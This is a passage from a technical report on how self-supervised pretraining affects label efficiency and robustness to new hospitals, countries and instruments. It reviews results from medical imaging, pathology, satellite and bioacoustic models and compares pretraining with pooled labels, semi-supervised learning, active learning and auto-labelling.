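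Even so, the encoder that did so badly at classifying satellite scenes outlined bleeding in the eye better than its web-trained counterpart. The type of task seems to matter more here than whether the pretraining images come from the same field. Outlining relies on the features of individual patches, which Agrawal and colleagues also found more useful when they tested DINOv3-SAT.

### Whether more data still helps

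Tinati and Tu's theory predicts diminishing returns. In the earlier worked example, ten million unlabelled images left an error of 0.003, so another 90 million could reduce it by only 0.0027.

Models pretrained on more data scored higher in some fields but not in others. In EEG-Arena, scores kept rising as the pretraining data grew from 600 to 30,000 hours. Among single-cell models, the scGPT version pretrained on 33 million cells did slightly worse than one pretrained on 10.3 million. In the matched satellite comparison, SatDINO used a far smaller collection than DINOv3-SAT but scored higher on every dataset. The two satellite models also differ in size and training, so the extra images did not necessarily do harm.

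More varied data might help even when more data of the same kind does not. *Revealing the Impact of Pre-training Data on Medical Foundation Models* (Zhou, 2025) describes a direct test with two retinal models. One learned from photographs from Moorfields and the other from photographs from a diabetes programme in Shanghai. Each had 904,170 images and the same training procedure, so only the source of the images differed.

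Both models performed competitively on images very different from their pretraining images. Zhou found differences in fairness between age groups, but sex and ethnicity had little effect. A model pretrained on a large archive from one country may therefore perform well on average in another, but the archive's mix of ages can still affect which patients the model serves best. Cryo-Bench similarly found that encoders pretrained without radar could handle radar images of glaciers.

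A much larger test of both amount and variety is under way. The Global RETFound project includes more than 100 research groups from over 65 countries and plans to use more than 100 million retinal photographs, according to the Chinese University of Hong Kong. That is over 100 times as many as the original RETFound used. To separate the effects of amount and variety, the project would need to train one model on a large sample from a few countries and another on a sample of the same size from all the participating countries.

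## Performance on data from new places and instruments

The fourth claim is that a pretrained model performs better under distribution shift. A small labelled set usually comes from one or two hospitals or regions, while the unlabelled data may cover many more, so pretraining can expose the model to more kinds of input. But the model can still rely on coincidences in the labelled set. For example, if most of the labelled cancers came from one hospital, it can learn to associate that hospital with cancer.

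The REMEDIS results showed that one model can outscore another on new data even if its accuracy drops as much or more. The same happened in PANGAEA's land-cover test in China, where the best pretrained model beat the network trained from random weights in the new region, although its score fell slightly more (32.7 points against 30.4). RETFound also lost much of its accuracy on outside patients but still beat its rivals on most diseases.

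A model can also lose little accuracy because it had little to begin with, as S12-DINO did on ice and snow. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, therefore measure effective robustness. They plot the accuracy of many models trained from scratch, with familiar data on one axis and new data on the other. The points lie close to a line, which predicts a model's accuracy on new data from its accuracy on familiar data. Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats this prediction. If the line predicts 60% for models that score 80% on familiar data, a pretrained model that scores 80% and then 66% has an effective robustness of 6 points. If the line predicts 64% for models that score 85% on familiar data, a pretrained model that scores 85% and then 64% has none, although it is more accurate on both kinds of data than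 a model trained from scratch that scores 80% and then 60%.

### Shifts that pretraining can fix

Cohen-Wang and colleagues first analysed logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe. They proved that training from starting weights w₀ ends at

ŵ = w* + w₀⊥

The first part, w*, depends only on the labelled data. The second, w₀⊥, is the part of the starting weights that acts on kinds of variation absent from the labelled data. Training on the labelled data never changes w₀⊥, so pretraining can affect the result only through this part.

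For example, a cancer classifier might have two inputs: x₁, which measures how abnormal the cells look, and x₂, which measures how far the stain departs from one laboratory's usual colour. If all the labelled slides come from that laboratory, x₂ is always 0. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its input, so the weight on x₂ stays wherever it started. Suppose it started at a random 0.8, and a slide arrives from a new laboratory with an x₂ of 3. The stain alone adds 2.4 to the sum inside the σ function. If the cells contribute −1, the probability of cancer should be 27%, but the classifier gives 80%. If pretraining had made the model insensitive to the stain, the weight would have started at 0 and the classifier would have given 27%.

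The result is different if the labelled slides come from two laboratories, one of which supplied most of the cancer slides. Then x₂ varies and helps predict the label, so training gives it the same weight from any starting point. Pretraining can't prevent this error, because it comes from the labelled data.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the theory by altering ImageNet in four ways, and the results agreed with it. Two of the changes added nothing new to the test images. In one, a colour tint no longer appeared with the classes it had accompanied in training, and in the other, some classes became more common and others rarer. Pretrained models had almost no effective robustness to these changes. Pretraining helped substantially with the other two changes, which gave the test images an unfamiliar tint or turned them upside down.

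They also compared 55 pretrained models with 78 trained from scratch. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs that closely resembles the original, no pretrained model had an effective robustness above 1.8 points, though the largest had learned from two billion captioned images. On sketches of the same objects, some pretrained models had much higher effective robustness. Several of these experiments include CLIP, which learned from captions, so the results concern pretraining in general and not only self-supervision.

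Real shifts often combine unfamiliar images with a biased training set. In one satellite test, models trained on images from 2002 to 2012 classified images from 2016 and 2017, and were scored on their accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. Starting from CLIP's weights and retraining the last layer on data balanced between regions each improved the score, and doing both improved it most. The two methods corrected largely different mistakes, as one would expect if pretraining helps with unfamiliar images and balancing helps with a biased training set.

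When labels are scarce, choosing them carefully may therefore work better than collecting as many as possible. In a large collection of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so models learn to use gender as a clue to hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues built a set of just 64 images by pairing photographs of women with copies edited to change only the hair colour. A pretrained model fine-tuned on these images was accurate, and it was more robust than one fine-tuned on the whole collection. Models trained from scratch on such pairs needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy. A pathology laboratory might get a similar benefit by scanning the same slides on several machines.

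### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Even if pretraining produces features that work everywhere, fine-tuning on data from one place can spoil them. *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) explains how. Fine-tuning usually starts with an untrained classifier on top of a good encoder. The early errors are large, and training reduces them by changing the encoder and the classifier together. This changes the features of images like the training images much more than those of other images. The classifier ends up fitted to the altered features and works poorly on images whose features changed little. According to the paper, this happens even with an extremely small learning rate.

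A linear probe avoids the problem but can't adapt the features to the task. The proposed compromise is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole network. The classifier is already good when fine-tuning begins, so fine-tuning needs to change the encoder less. On the study's datasets, this method was 1% more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar data and 10% more accurate on shifted data. Much of a model's performance in a new place may therefore depend on how it is adapted.

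### An early test with unlabelled data

If pretraining helps because the model sees more kinds of input, unlabelled data from the new place should be especially useful. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021), a major early test of this idea, added unlabelled data to eight datasets in which training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice, such as tissue slides coming from different hospitals. According to a presentation of the work, the unlabelled data could come from the places that supplied the training labels, from the test places or from others.

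The benchmark compared self-supervised pretraining with two other approaches. One trains the model to produce similar features for different places, and the other trains it on its own predictions for unlabelled data. Many methods did no better than ordinary supervised training, and some did worse. The only clear successes were on two image datasets, Camelyon17 (tissue slides) and FMoW (satellite images). For text, continuing to pretrain a language model on the unlabelled data did not help.

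These results established that having unlabelled data from a new place does not guarantee better performance there. They predate most of the models in this report, so they do not show what current models can do. The two successes were in fields where later researchers have pretrained much larger models.

### Brain scans from India and Boston, tested in Denmark

The FOMO25 competition tested pretrained models with very few labels and a shift between continents. The teams adapted their models to three tasks:

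- **Infarcts:** detecting brain tissue damaged by a lack of blood, with 21 labelled cases from India
- **Meningiomas:** outlining tumours that grow in the membranes around the brain, with 23 labelled cases from India
- **Age:** estimating a person's age from a scan, with 200 labelled cases from Boston

The organisers then tested the models on scans from several Danish hospitals, with 320 cases for infarcts, 107 for meningiomas and 800 for age. They also trained two supervised baselines for each task, one on the same labelled scans the teams used and the other on a separate set of labelled Danish scans. The table compares both with the best entry in the Method Track, where teams could pretrain only on the competition's own scans. The baselines' scores were calculated from the gains Munk and colleagues report.

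| Task and score | Supervised, same labels | Best pretrained | Supervised, Danish labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infarcts (AUROC) | 0.579 | **0.789** | 0.684 (80 cases) |
| Meningiomas (Dice) | 0.089 | **0.261** | 0.244 (25 cases) |
| Age (mean error in years) | 16.79 | **10.96** | 13.05 (200 cases) |

The gains over the baseline with the same labels are large, at 21 AUROC points, 17 Dice points and 5.8 years. Overall, 16 of the 19 pretrained models ranked above this baseline. Two also ranked above the baseline trained on Danish scans, a much harder test, although only the winner's lead was statistically significant. The winning entry, by Gordaliza and colleagues, also used health labels during pretraining, so self-supervision may not account for all of its gains.

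A different model was best in each row of the table, so no model achieved all three gains. The best model for infarcts had a Dice of only 0.003 for meningiomas, and its age error of 17.62 years was worse than the supervised baseline's. The overall winner was close to the top for infarcts (0.782) and first for age, but its Dice for meningiomas was 0.095, barely above the baseline's 0.089. Only eight of the 19 models outlined meningiomas better than the baseline with the same labels. A hospital that had to pick a model before seeing the Danish results could expect a smaller improvement than the gains in the table.

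The outlines were also poor in absolute terms. The best Dice score in either track was 0.275. At that score, a predicted tumour the same size as the true one would overlap just over a quarter of it. Munk and colleagues note that the Indian and Danish tumours may differ in size and location, so the difference in scanners may not be the only cause.

The Open Track allowed any pretraining data, but none of its entries significantly beat the Danish-trained baseline overall. One team used more than a million scans, by the organisers' estimate, and came sixth of nine. However, many entries were based on models from the similar SSL3D competition, so the track was a weak test of whether more data helps.

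For meningiomas and age, the two supervised baselines had nearly the same number of labels, so the gap between them (about 0.15 in Dice and 3.7 years in age error) is mostly due to using labels from another country. The best pretrained models more than closed this gap, which is strong evidence that pretraining can raise scores in a new place. It does not show that they lost less accuracy there, because the organisers did not test any model on further scans from India or Boston to see how far its scores fell. A pretrained model might make better use of 23 labels wherever it is tested.

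Two features of the competition may have made the gains larger than a hospital would see. Teams could fine-tune their models as they liked, so careful tuning may explain some of the difference. They could also submit as many versions as they wanted to a practice leaderboard that used labelled Danish scans. They never saw the labels, but they could choose the designs that scored best on the Danish scans, which a hospital with no labelled scans of its own could not do.

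### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

As the liver fibrosis audit showed, a simple probe can often identify which hospital a slide came from using a pathology model's features. How much this signal matters for diagnosis depends on how strong it is compared with the biological signal.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a robustness index to measure this. They took 2,000 small images, or patches, covering five types of cancer and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre. The index divides one total by the other:

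R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

A neighbour can count in both totals. If 37 of a typical patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and all 50 come from its centre, R is 37/50, or 0.74, the value for the model Phikon-v2. If 36 share its cancer type and 30 come from its centre, R is 36/30, or 1.2, the value for Virchow2. Virchow2 was the only one of the ten models with an R above 1.

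The index shows whether information about cancer type or medical centre is stronger in the features, so it has to be read together with accuracy. Even features that contained no information would score about 1 on this set of patches, because a random neighbour is as likely to have the same cancer type as to come from the same medical centre. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's features identified the cancer type with 83.0% accuracy and the medical centre with 99.3%.

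de Jong and colleagues also showed that this information can cause wrong predictions. They used a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, and looked at the neighbours responsible for its mistakes. If the centre had no influence, one in five of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This kind of classifier is especially vulnerable because it uses all the features equally, whereas a linear probe can learn to give some of them little weight.

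A linear probe can also learn to predict a diagnosis from signs of the hospital if the two are correlated in the labelled data. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a model that confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues' analysis, pretraining cannot fix this kind of bias.

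*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) later tested 20 models on about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all of them. Simple classifiers could identify the hospital from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the study's revised robustness index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. These values are not comparable with those of the first index, since Virchow2 scored 1.2 on the first and 0.858 in a recent test with the revised one.

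More pretraining data seems to help. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, the study found a correlation of 0.69 between the size of a model's training data and its robustness. The models with the most data often differ in other ways too, so the correlation does not prove that the extra data made them more robust. Correcting the stain colours and adjusting the features for differences between centres also reduced errors but did not eliminate them.

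Robust features do not guarantee good results on new slides. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven models on grading prostate cancer, using nine slides from nine patients at one hospital. They compared accuracy on patches from slides used to train the classifier with accuracy on a slide left out of training.

| Model | Slide identified | Accuracy, same slide | Accuracy, new slide | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
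| HistoEncoder | 90.3% | **79.6%** | **59.7%** | **19.9 points** |
| Phikon | 84.6% | 74.6% | 47.7% | 26.9 points |
| Virchow2 | 81.0% | 71.8% | 47.2% | 24.6 points |

The paper gives Virchow2's drop in accuracy as 20.2 points, but the two accuracies it reports for the model differ by 24.6. HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, had the features from which a patch's slide could be identified most clearly, but it also had the highest accuracy on new slides and the smallest drop. Its features evidently contained more information about both the slide and the disease. These rankings are uncertain because there were only nine slides, and they apply to new patients, not new hospitals.

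Comparisons with conventional networks are more favourable to pretraining. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) tested twelve pathology models under eleven realistic kinds of image change and on data chosen to differ from the training data. The pathology models consistently beat convolutional networks on both tests, although mid-sized models did at least as well as larger ones. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that pathology models were encouragingly robust when classifying soft-tissue tumours, particularly when the training set included a few slides with different stains. A few labelled slides from the new setting may therefore improve robustness beyond what pretraining alone achieves.

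Further training can also weaken the hospital signature. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models to be less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and Phikon-v2's rose from 0.47 to 0.81. Phikon-v2's features for lymph-node patches had grouped mainly by hospital, but after fine-tuning they grouped mainly by whether the tissue contained cancer, even though the fine-tuning used no slides from those hospitals. Average scores also rose slightly on two other sets of tasks, predicting gene activity and classifying whole slides. These results suggest that the original pretraining had captured the relevant biology but had not made it prominent enough in the features. The researchers work for Waiv, the company that released two of the improved models, so an outside test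 would be useful.

### Mapping fields in another country

*Auditing GeoFM Evaluation for Field-Extent Segmentation* (Pant, 2026) tested satellite models on deciding whether each pixel lies inside a farmer's field. The data came from India, Cambodia, Vietnam, Kenya, France and the Netherlands. Each model was trained on one country at a time and tested on each of the other five, which gives 30 transfers.

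The choice of labels greatly affected how hard the task looked. Outlines of real fields are scarce, so researchers sometimes substitute the cropland class from WorldCover, a global land-cover map. With real field outlines, a simple classifier that used one pixel at a time had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.82, depending on the country. With the substitute labels, the same classifier scored 0.79 to 0.96 on the same images. The substitute task is easier because cropland has a recognisable colour, while finding the extent of a field requires information from the surrounding pixels.

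The apparent benefit of pretraining also depended on the baseline. With the real outlines from India, a linear probe on the pretrained model Prithvi scored 0.983, compared with 0.574 for the single-pixel classifier and 0.941 for a U-Net trained from random weights. In the other five countries, the U-Net beat the Prithvi probe.

The next table shows how the U-Net and two pretrained models performed when tested on data from another country. The frozen versions use a trained decoder instead of a linear probe. The home scores are averages over the six countries, calculated from Pant's results for each one.

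| Model | AUROC at home | AUROC abroad | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, random start | **0.950** | **0.826** | 0.124 |
| TerraMind, frozen | 0.902 | 0.781 | **0.121** |
| TerraMind, fine-tuned | 0.915 | 0.781 | 0.134 |
| Prithvi, fine-tuned | 0.933 | 0.780 | 0.153 |
| Prithvi, frozen | 0.915 | 0.767 | 0.148 |

The U-Net had the highest average score abroad. Frozen TerraMind's score fell very slightly less than the U-Net's, but only because it started lower. The scores of both versions of Prithvi fell more than the U-Net's.

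Most of the U-Net's lead over frozen TerraMind comes from the five transfers in which the models were trained on Kenyan images. On these, the U-Net averaged 0.814 and frozen TerraMind 0.575. The Kenyan training set has only 155 images, and only about 0.1% of their pixels lie inside a mapped field. The U-Net did far better even though positive labels were very scarce, which is when pretraining is supposed to help most. Pant suggests that the frozen features may lack what this task needs. Some Kenyan fields may also be missing from the labels, though a check on three regions did not show that this caused the gap.

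Without Kenya, frozen TerraMind and the U-Net scored almost the same, at 0.839 and 0.842. Freezing the encoder worked better than fine-tuning it in these 20 transfers, by 0.025 for TerraMind and 0.006 for Prithvi. This fits Kumar and colleagues' explanation of how fine-tuning damages features. But Pant left out Kenya after seeing how badly the models did there, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the full set of transfers.

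Which model does better also depends on the metric. AUROC measures how well a model ranks pixels, but a map needs a cut-off that separates field from non-field. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, frozen TerraMind had an average IoU of 0.353 over all 30 transfers, slightly ahead of the U-Net's 0.335. Someone mapping a country without local labels has no data for choosing a better cut-off, so this small advantage may matter more to them than the U-Net's lead in AUROC.

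## Other ways to need fewer labels

Self-supervised pretraining is one of several ways to save expert time. Researchers can also pool existing labels, extract labels from their field's records, let a model label the remaining data, choose which cases to label, or have a general-purpose model do the labelling. Outperforming a network that starts from random or ImageNet weights does not show that self-supervision saves more labels than these methods. AlphaGenome, for example, relies on plentiful measurements of a related kind. In retinal tests, networks pretrained on ImageNet's labels often matched RETFound.

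### Pooling labels from many datasets

Hospitals and research groups have published many labelled chest X-ray datasets, but with different lists of findings. One covers 14 conditions, another six diagnoses and a third only tuberculosis. Ma, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Ark*, describe a way to train one encoder on all of them without merging the lists:

1. Attach a separate classifier to the encoder for each dataset, with that dataset's own classes.
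2. Train on the datasets one after another, and repeat the cycle many times. (Mixing them in each batch hardly worked.)
3. After each dataset, update a teacher network by averaging, as in DINO. The network in training must also match the teacher's features, which helps it to remember the earlier datasets.
4. Discard the classifiers and keep the teacher's encoder.

The table compares two Ark models with an encoder of the same design that learned from 926,000 unlabelled X-rays by masked reconstruction. All three started from ImageNet weights, and the researchers fine-tuned them in the same way. The scores are AUROC in percent, except those for RSNA, which are accuracy.

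| Dataset | Training images | ImageNet labels only | Masked reconstruction | Ark-5 | Ark-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 223,414 | 87.80 | 88.37 | 88.73 | **89.14** |
| ChestX-ray14 | 75,312 | 81.73 | 83.04 | 82.87 | **83.05** |
| RSNA Pneumonia | 21,295 | 73.44 | 74.09 | 74.73 | **74.76** |
| VinDr-CXR | 15,000 | 90.35 | 91.71 | 94.67 | **95.07** |
| Shenzhen (tuberculosis) | 463 | 93.35 | 95.76 | 98.92 | **98.99** |

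Ark-5 used 335,000 X-rays, about a third as many as the masked model, and still scored higher on four of the five datasets. Its lead was about three points on the two smallest datasets and less than one point on CheXpert and RSNA. Labels from other hospitals therefore seem to help most when a dataset has few of its own. But Ark's pretraining included all five datasets, except for their test images, so these results do not show how well Ark would do on a disease that none of the pooled datasets covers.

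In an outside test, *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) compared a later version, Ark+, with RAD-DINO, which learned from 838,000 images by self-supervision. With linear probes, Ark+ had an AUROC of 0.964 for pneumothorax (air around the lung), and RAD-DINO had 0.915. For an enlarged heart, the scores were 0.939 and 0.922. Fine-tuning changed little. The Ark+ encoder is more than twice as large and takes larger images, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

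A network trained from random weights scored 0.887 for pneumothorax, well below both. However, it had the highest Dice score, 0.478, for outlining the pneumothorax. These tests used about 3,000 labelled training images for each diagnosis, so they provide little evidence about very small datasets.

Neither kind of pretraining stopped linear probes from relying on a shortcut in the labelled data. About 74% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a chest tube, the usual treatment, compared with 11% of the other patients. When the pneumothorax was small and there was no tube, the probes did no better than guessing on any of the models.

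For CT scans, *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* introduces SuPreM, a set of models pretrained on human-checked organ outlines from the AbdomenAtlas collection. These models transferred to new tasks better than self-supervised models, with both small and large training sets. Because the outlines take so much work to make, this approach is worthwhile mainly when one group makes them and many others reuse the model.

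### Labels from existing records

Most of Ark's labels did not require a radiologist to look at an image again. CheXpert, which supplied two thirds of Ark-5's images, has labels that software extracted from radiology reports. Ark-6 added 368,879 X-rays labelled in the same way, which brought the share of images with such labels to at least 84%. The addition raised the five scores by 0.03 to 0.41 points, though part of this gain may come from the extra images themselves.

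*Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images* explains how the CheXpert software works. The software searches the summary section of each report for phrases that radiologists have listed, and classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It then combines the mentions into a label for each of 14 observations. A radiologist had to read 1,000 reports to choose the observations, and the software labelled 224,316 images.

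The method also introduces errors. The software counts a mention as positive when it cannot classify it, and leaves the label blank when a report does not mention the finding. *Validation of a Deep Learning Chest X-ray Interpretation Model* lists words with similar meanings and missing information as the main difficulties. A language model could replace the phrase lists and should handle unusual wording better, but it cannot recover a finding that the radiologist did not write down.

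The level of detail in the labels matters too. Google's chest X-ray model learned from 821,544 images, most of them private, whose labels distinguished only normal from abnormal. In linear probes, Ark-6 did significantly better than Google's model on four of six datasets, with a network less than a fifth of the size. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* likewise found that adding structured labels to pretraining on reports improved an X-ray encoder.

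Labels can be drawn from existing records only in fields where people write down the answers as part of their ordinary work. Radiologists do this for nearly every scan, but nobody writes a report on each satellite image of a farm, and protein databases do not record how each mutation changes an enzyme.

### Animal sounds

Google DeepMind's Perch 2.0, one of the leading models ecologists can use to identify species from sound recordings, learned mainly from labels. It did so even though the field seems well suited to self-supervision, because microphones can record for months and few people can recognise thousands of species by ear.

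*Perch 2.0* (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on 1.5 million labelled recordings to recognise 14,597 species and 198 other kinds of sound. The model also trained on a self-supervised task, identifying which recording a five-second clip came from, so its training was not purely supervised.

On BirdSet, a set of bird recordings from the Americas, Perch 2.0 had an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.886 for the self-supervised BirdMAE. A fine-tuned BirdMAE scored slightly higher on average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking (0.440 against 0.431). Perch 2.0 was not fine-tuned, but its pretraining had already included identifying bird species. On a second benchmark, covering many kinds of animal, a linear probe on Perch 2.0 was 83.8% accurate, compared with 81.7% for a fine-tuned self-supervised model, AVES.

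Van Merriënboer and colleagues suggest several reasons why supervision works so well here:

- Self-supervised image models such as DINOv2 learned from about a hundred times as many examples as the main collections of animal recordings contain.
- Researchers may not yet have found the right augmentations for animal sounds.
- Telling closely related species apart forces a model to learn fine detail. When the researchers merged the species into coarser groups, the features transferred less well.

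In *Masked Autoencoders with Limited Data* (2026), extra masked pretraining on animal sounds helped little and sometimes made an existing audio model worse, which supports the point about data. How researchers test the features may also matter. *Multi-layer attentive probing improves transfer of audio representations for bioacoustics* (2026) notes that an earlier comparison of the two kinds of model used only a linear probe on the last layer, which may miss information in other layers.

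The evidence on unfamiliar sounds conflicts. *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks* (Burns, Harrell and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on a few labelled recordings of marine mammals, which were almost absent from Perch 2.0's training data. Perch 2.0 did better on most tasks than the other models, including two versions of AVES. However, *Beyond task performance* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that supervised models separate species more clearly, while self-supervised ones generalise better to other kinds of recording. Perch's own developers ran the whale tests, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

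Few fields could copy Perch, because about 95% of its recordings came from Xeno-Canto and iNaturalist, two websites where volunteers share and identify wildlife observations. No comparable community of amateurs grades retinal scans or outlines tumours.

### Letting the model label the rest

Semi-supervised learning trains on labelled and unlabelled data together. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S5*, apply a widely used version, FixMatch, to satellite and aerial images:

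1. Train the model on the labelled images as usual.
2. Make a lightly altered copy of each unlabelled image, for example by cropping or flipping it, and let the model predict the class of every pixel.
3. Keep a prediction as a pseudo-label only if its probability is at least 0.95.
4. Alter the image more heavily, for example by changing its colours and blurring it, and train the model to predict the same pseudo-labels.

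The total loss is

L = L_s + λL_u

where L_s is the loss on the labelled images, L_u is the loss on the pseudo-labels, and λ sets the weight of the unlabelled data. If the model gives a pixel a 97% probability of being a ship in the light version and 60% in the heavy version, that pixel adds −log 0.6, or 0.51, to the sum behind L_u. If the light version gives only 80%, the pixel adds nothing.

Lv and colleagues tested this method with and without masked pretraining. The labelled set had 38,936 images, and the unlabelled collection had a million. After pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on two mapping datasets, scored by mIoU, and one object-detection dataset, scored by mean average precision.

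| Pretraining | Vaihingen (mapping) | LoveDA (mapping) | DIOR-R (detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, random weights | 65.7 | 35.4 | 49.8 |
| Semi-supervised only | 74.0 | 44.3 | 53.0 |
| Masked reconstruction only | 78.3 | 52.5 | 68.0 |
| Both | **79.9** | **54.5** | **69.6** |

Masked reconstruction alone did better than semi-supervised training alone, although it used no labels. This is good evidence that self-supervision can provide most of the improvement over random weights. Adding the semi-supervised stage gained another 1.5 to 2.0 points, so the two methods complement each other. That stage also added the 38,936 human-labelled images, which may account for some of the gain.

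The choice of unlabelled images also mattered. On the dataset that supplied the labels, 100,000 randomly chosen unlabelled images raised the score from 65.9 to 66.3. Choosing 100,000 varied images on which the model was already confident raised it to 67.7.

Semi-supervised learning needs a labelled set that contains every class of interest, and a first model accurate enough that most of its pseudo-labels are correct. If the model mislabels one crop as another with high confidence, it will train on that error. Rare diseases are especially difficult, because a model trained on ten cases has little basis for labelling new ones with confidence.

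### Choosing which cases to label

Active learning tries to spend expert time on the most useful cases. A model trained on a small labelled set ranks the unlabelled cases, an expert labels those at the top, and the model trains again on the larger set. One common way to rank the cases is by entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the model's probability for class k. With two classes, probabilities of 50% and 50% give an entropy of 0.69, while 97% and 3% give 0.13. Having an expert confirm the second case would add little information, so the first goes to the top of the list. Lv and colleagues used entropy for the opposite purpose, to find images safe enough to label automatically. A project could do both, sending the uncertain images to an expert and letting the model label the rest.

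Careful selection should help most when the cases of interest are rare. Pham notes that more than 95% of the images from an aerial animal survey may contain no animals, so an expert labelling random images would spend nearly all their time on empty ones. In the earlier example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000, an expert would need to read about 40,000 randomly chosen retinal photographs to find 40 cases. If a rough model ranked the photographs and 40 cases were among its top 2,000 (an invented figure), the expert could find them by reading 95% fewer photographs. The hospital would still need an archive large enough to contain the cases.

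Active learning needs experts available for several rounds of labelling and a first model that ranks cases better than chance. It also needs a separate, randomly chosen test set, because the selected cases are unusually difficult or unusually likely to be positive. Good pretrained features can help with the first round. Van Merriënboer and colleagues designed Perch 2.0 partly so that an ecologist could search an archive for sounds similar to a single example. The benchmarks in earlier sections did not test active learning, so they cannot show whether it saves more labels than pretraining.

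### General-purpose models as annotators

A model built for general use may be able to label specialised data. The Segment Anything Model (SAM) outlines objects in images of many kinds. To build the satellite dataset SAMRS, researchers gave SAM boxes that people had already drawn around objects, and SAM turned them into outlines. Lv and colleagues report that a network pretrained on these outlines scored 0.1 to 0.7 points higher on four mapping datasets than one of the same design that relied on masked pretraining. The outlines took little extra human work, but the gain was small, and people still had to find and name the objects.

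In medicine, *Accurate auto-labeling of chest X-ray images based on quantitative similarity* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2022) uses a specialised model instead. The system compares each new X-ray with reference cases from the model's training set, and the user sets how similar the images must be based on the accuracy required.

Pretraining would save less work if each label took less time to make, even if the label-efficiency ratio stayed the same. In the Mississippi land-cover study, pretraining saved roughly 250 labelled patches, or about 125 hours at half an hour each. If a general-purpose model drafted each map and a person corrected it in five minutes, labelling those 250 patches would take only about 21 hours.

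Errors offset part of the saving. If an annotator gets 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong at random, the signal in the labels shrinks to 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8 of its full strength. A linear model then needs at least 1/0.8², or about 1.6, times as many labels to be equally accurate. With 20% wrong, it needs at least 2.8 times as many. That may be worthwhile if the labels cost almost nothing. But an annotator that always misses small lesions will teach the new model to miss them too, however many images it labels. Only an expert-labelled test set would reveal the problem.

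A general-purpose annotator can also label only what it can detect in the data. It could save a radiologist time on a visible tumour, but it cannot replace a field visit or a laboratory experiment when the data does not contain the answer. Pretraining is still valuable in such cases if it reduces the number of measurements needed.

### Tasks that nobody has labelled yet

Most of these alternatives require someone to choose the classes in advance, whereas self-supervised pretraining does not. One encoder can therefore be used later for tasks nobody had in mind when it was trained. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* argues that supervised models extract only the minimum needed for their training task and ignore the wider context.

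Some chest X-ray results fit this argument. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* compares RAD-DINO with MI2, a model trained on images and text. As the training data grew, MI2 improved more on the findings that radiologists report, while RAD-DINO was stronger on tasks involving tubes. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) describes CheXFound, a self-supervised model that beat RAD-DINO and two other models across 40 findings, both common and rare. The same frozen encoder was also used to estimate patients' disease risk.

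But supervised features can serve new tasks too, if the labels are varied enough. Perch 2.0 worked on whale recordings after learning mostly from recordings of birds. Ark learned only from diagnoses, yet after fine-tuning it outlined lungs, hearts and ribs better than the masked model did. The case for self-supervision is therefore stronger in fields whose existing labels cover only a few categories.

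Self-supervised features are also more reproducible. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in their random starting point, then compared which chest X-rays each model placed closest to a given one. Pairs trained on labels shared only 6% to 10% of these neighbours, while pairs trained by self-distillation, masked reconstruction or contrastive learning shared 41% to 80%. If a hospital used a label-supervised model to search for similar past cases, retraining the model could therefore change most of the results. Reproducibility matters less for diagnosis, since agreement between models had no significant association with accuracy.

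The same study found a way to save labels when a hospital replaces its encoder. The researchers used 4,096 unlabelled X-rays to fit a linear map from the new encoder's features to the old one's. Existing classifiers for 14 chest findings then kept 98.7% of their original AUROC on the new encoder, without new labels.
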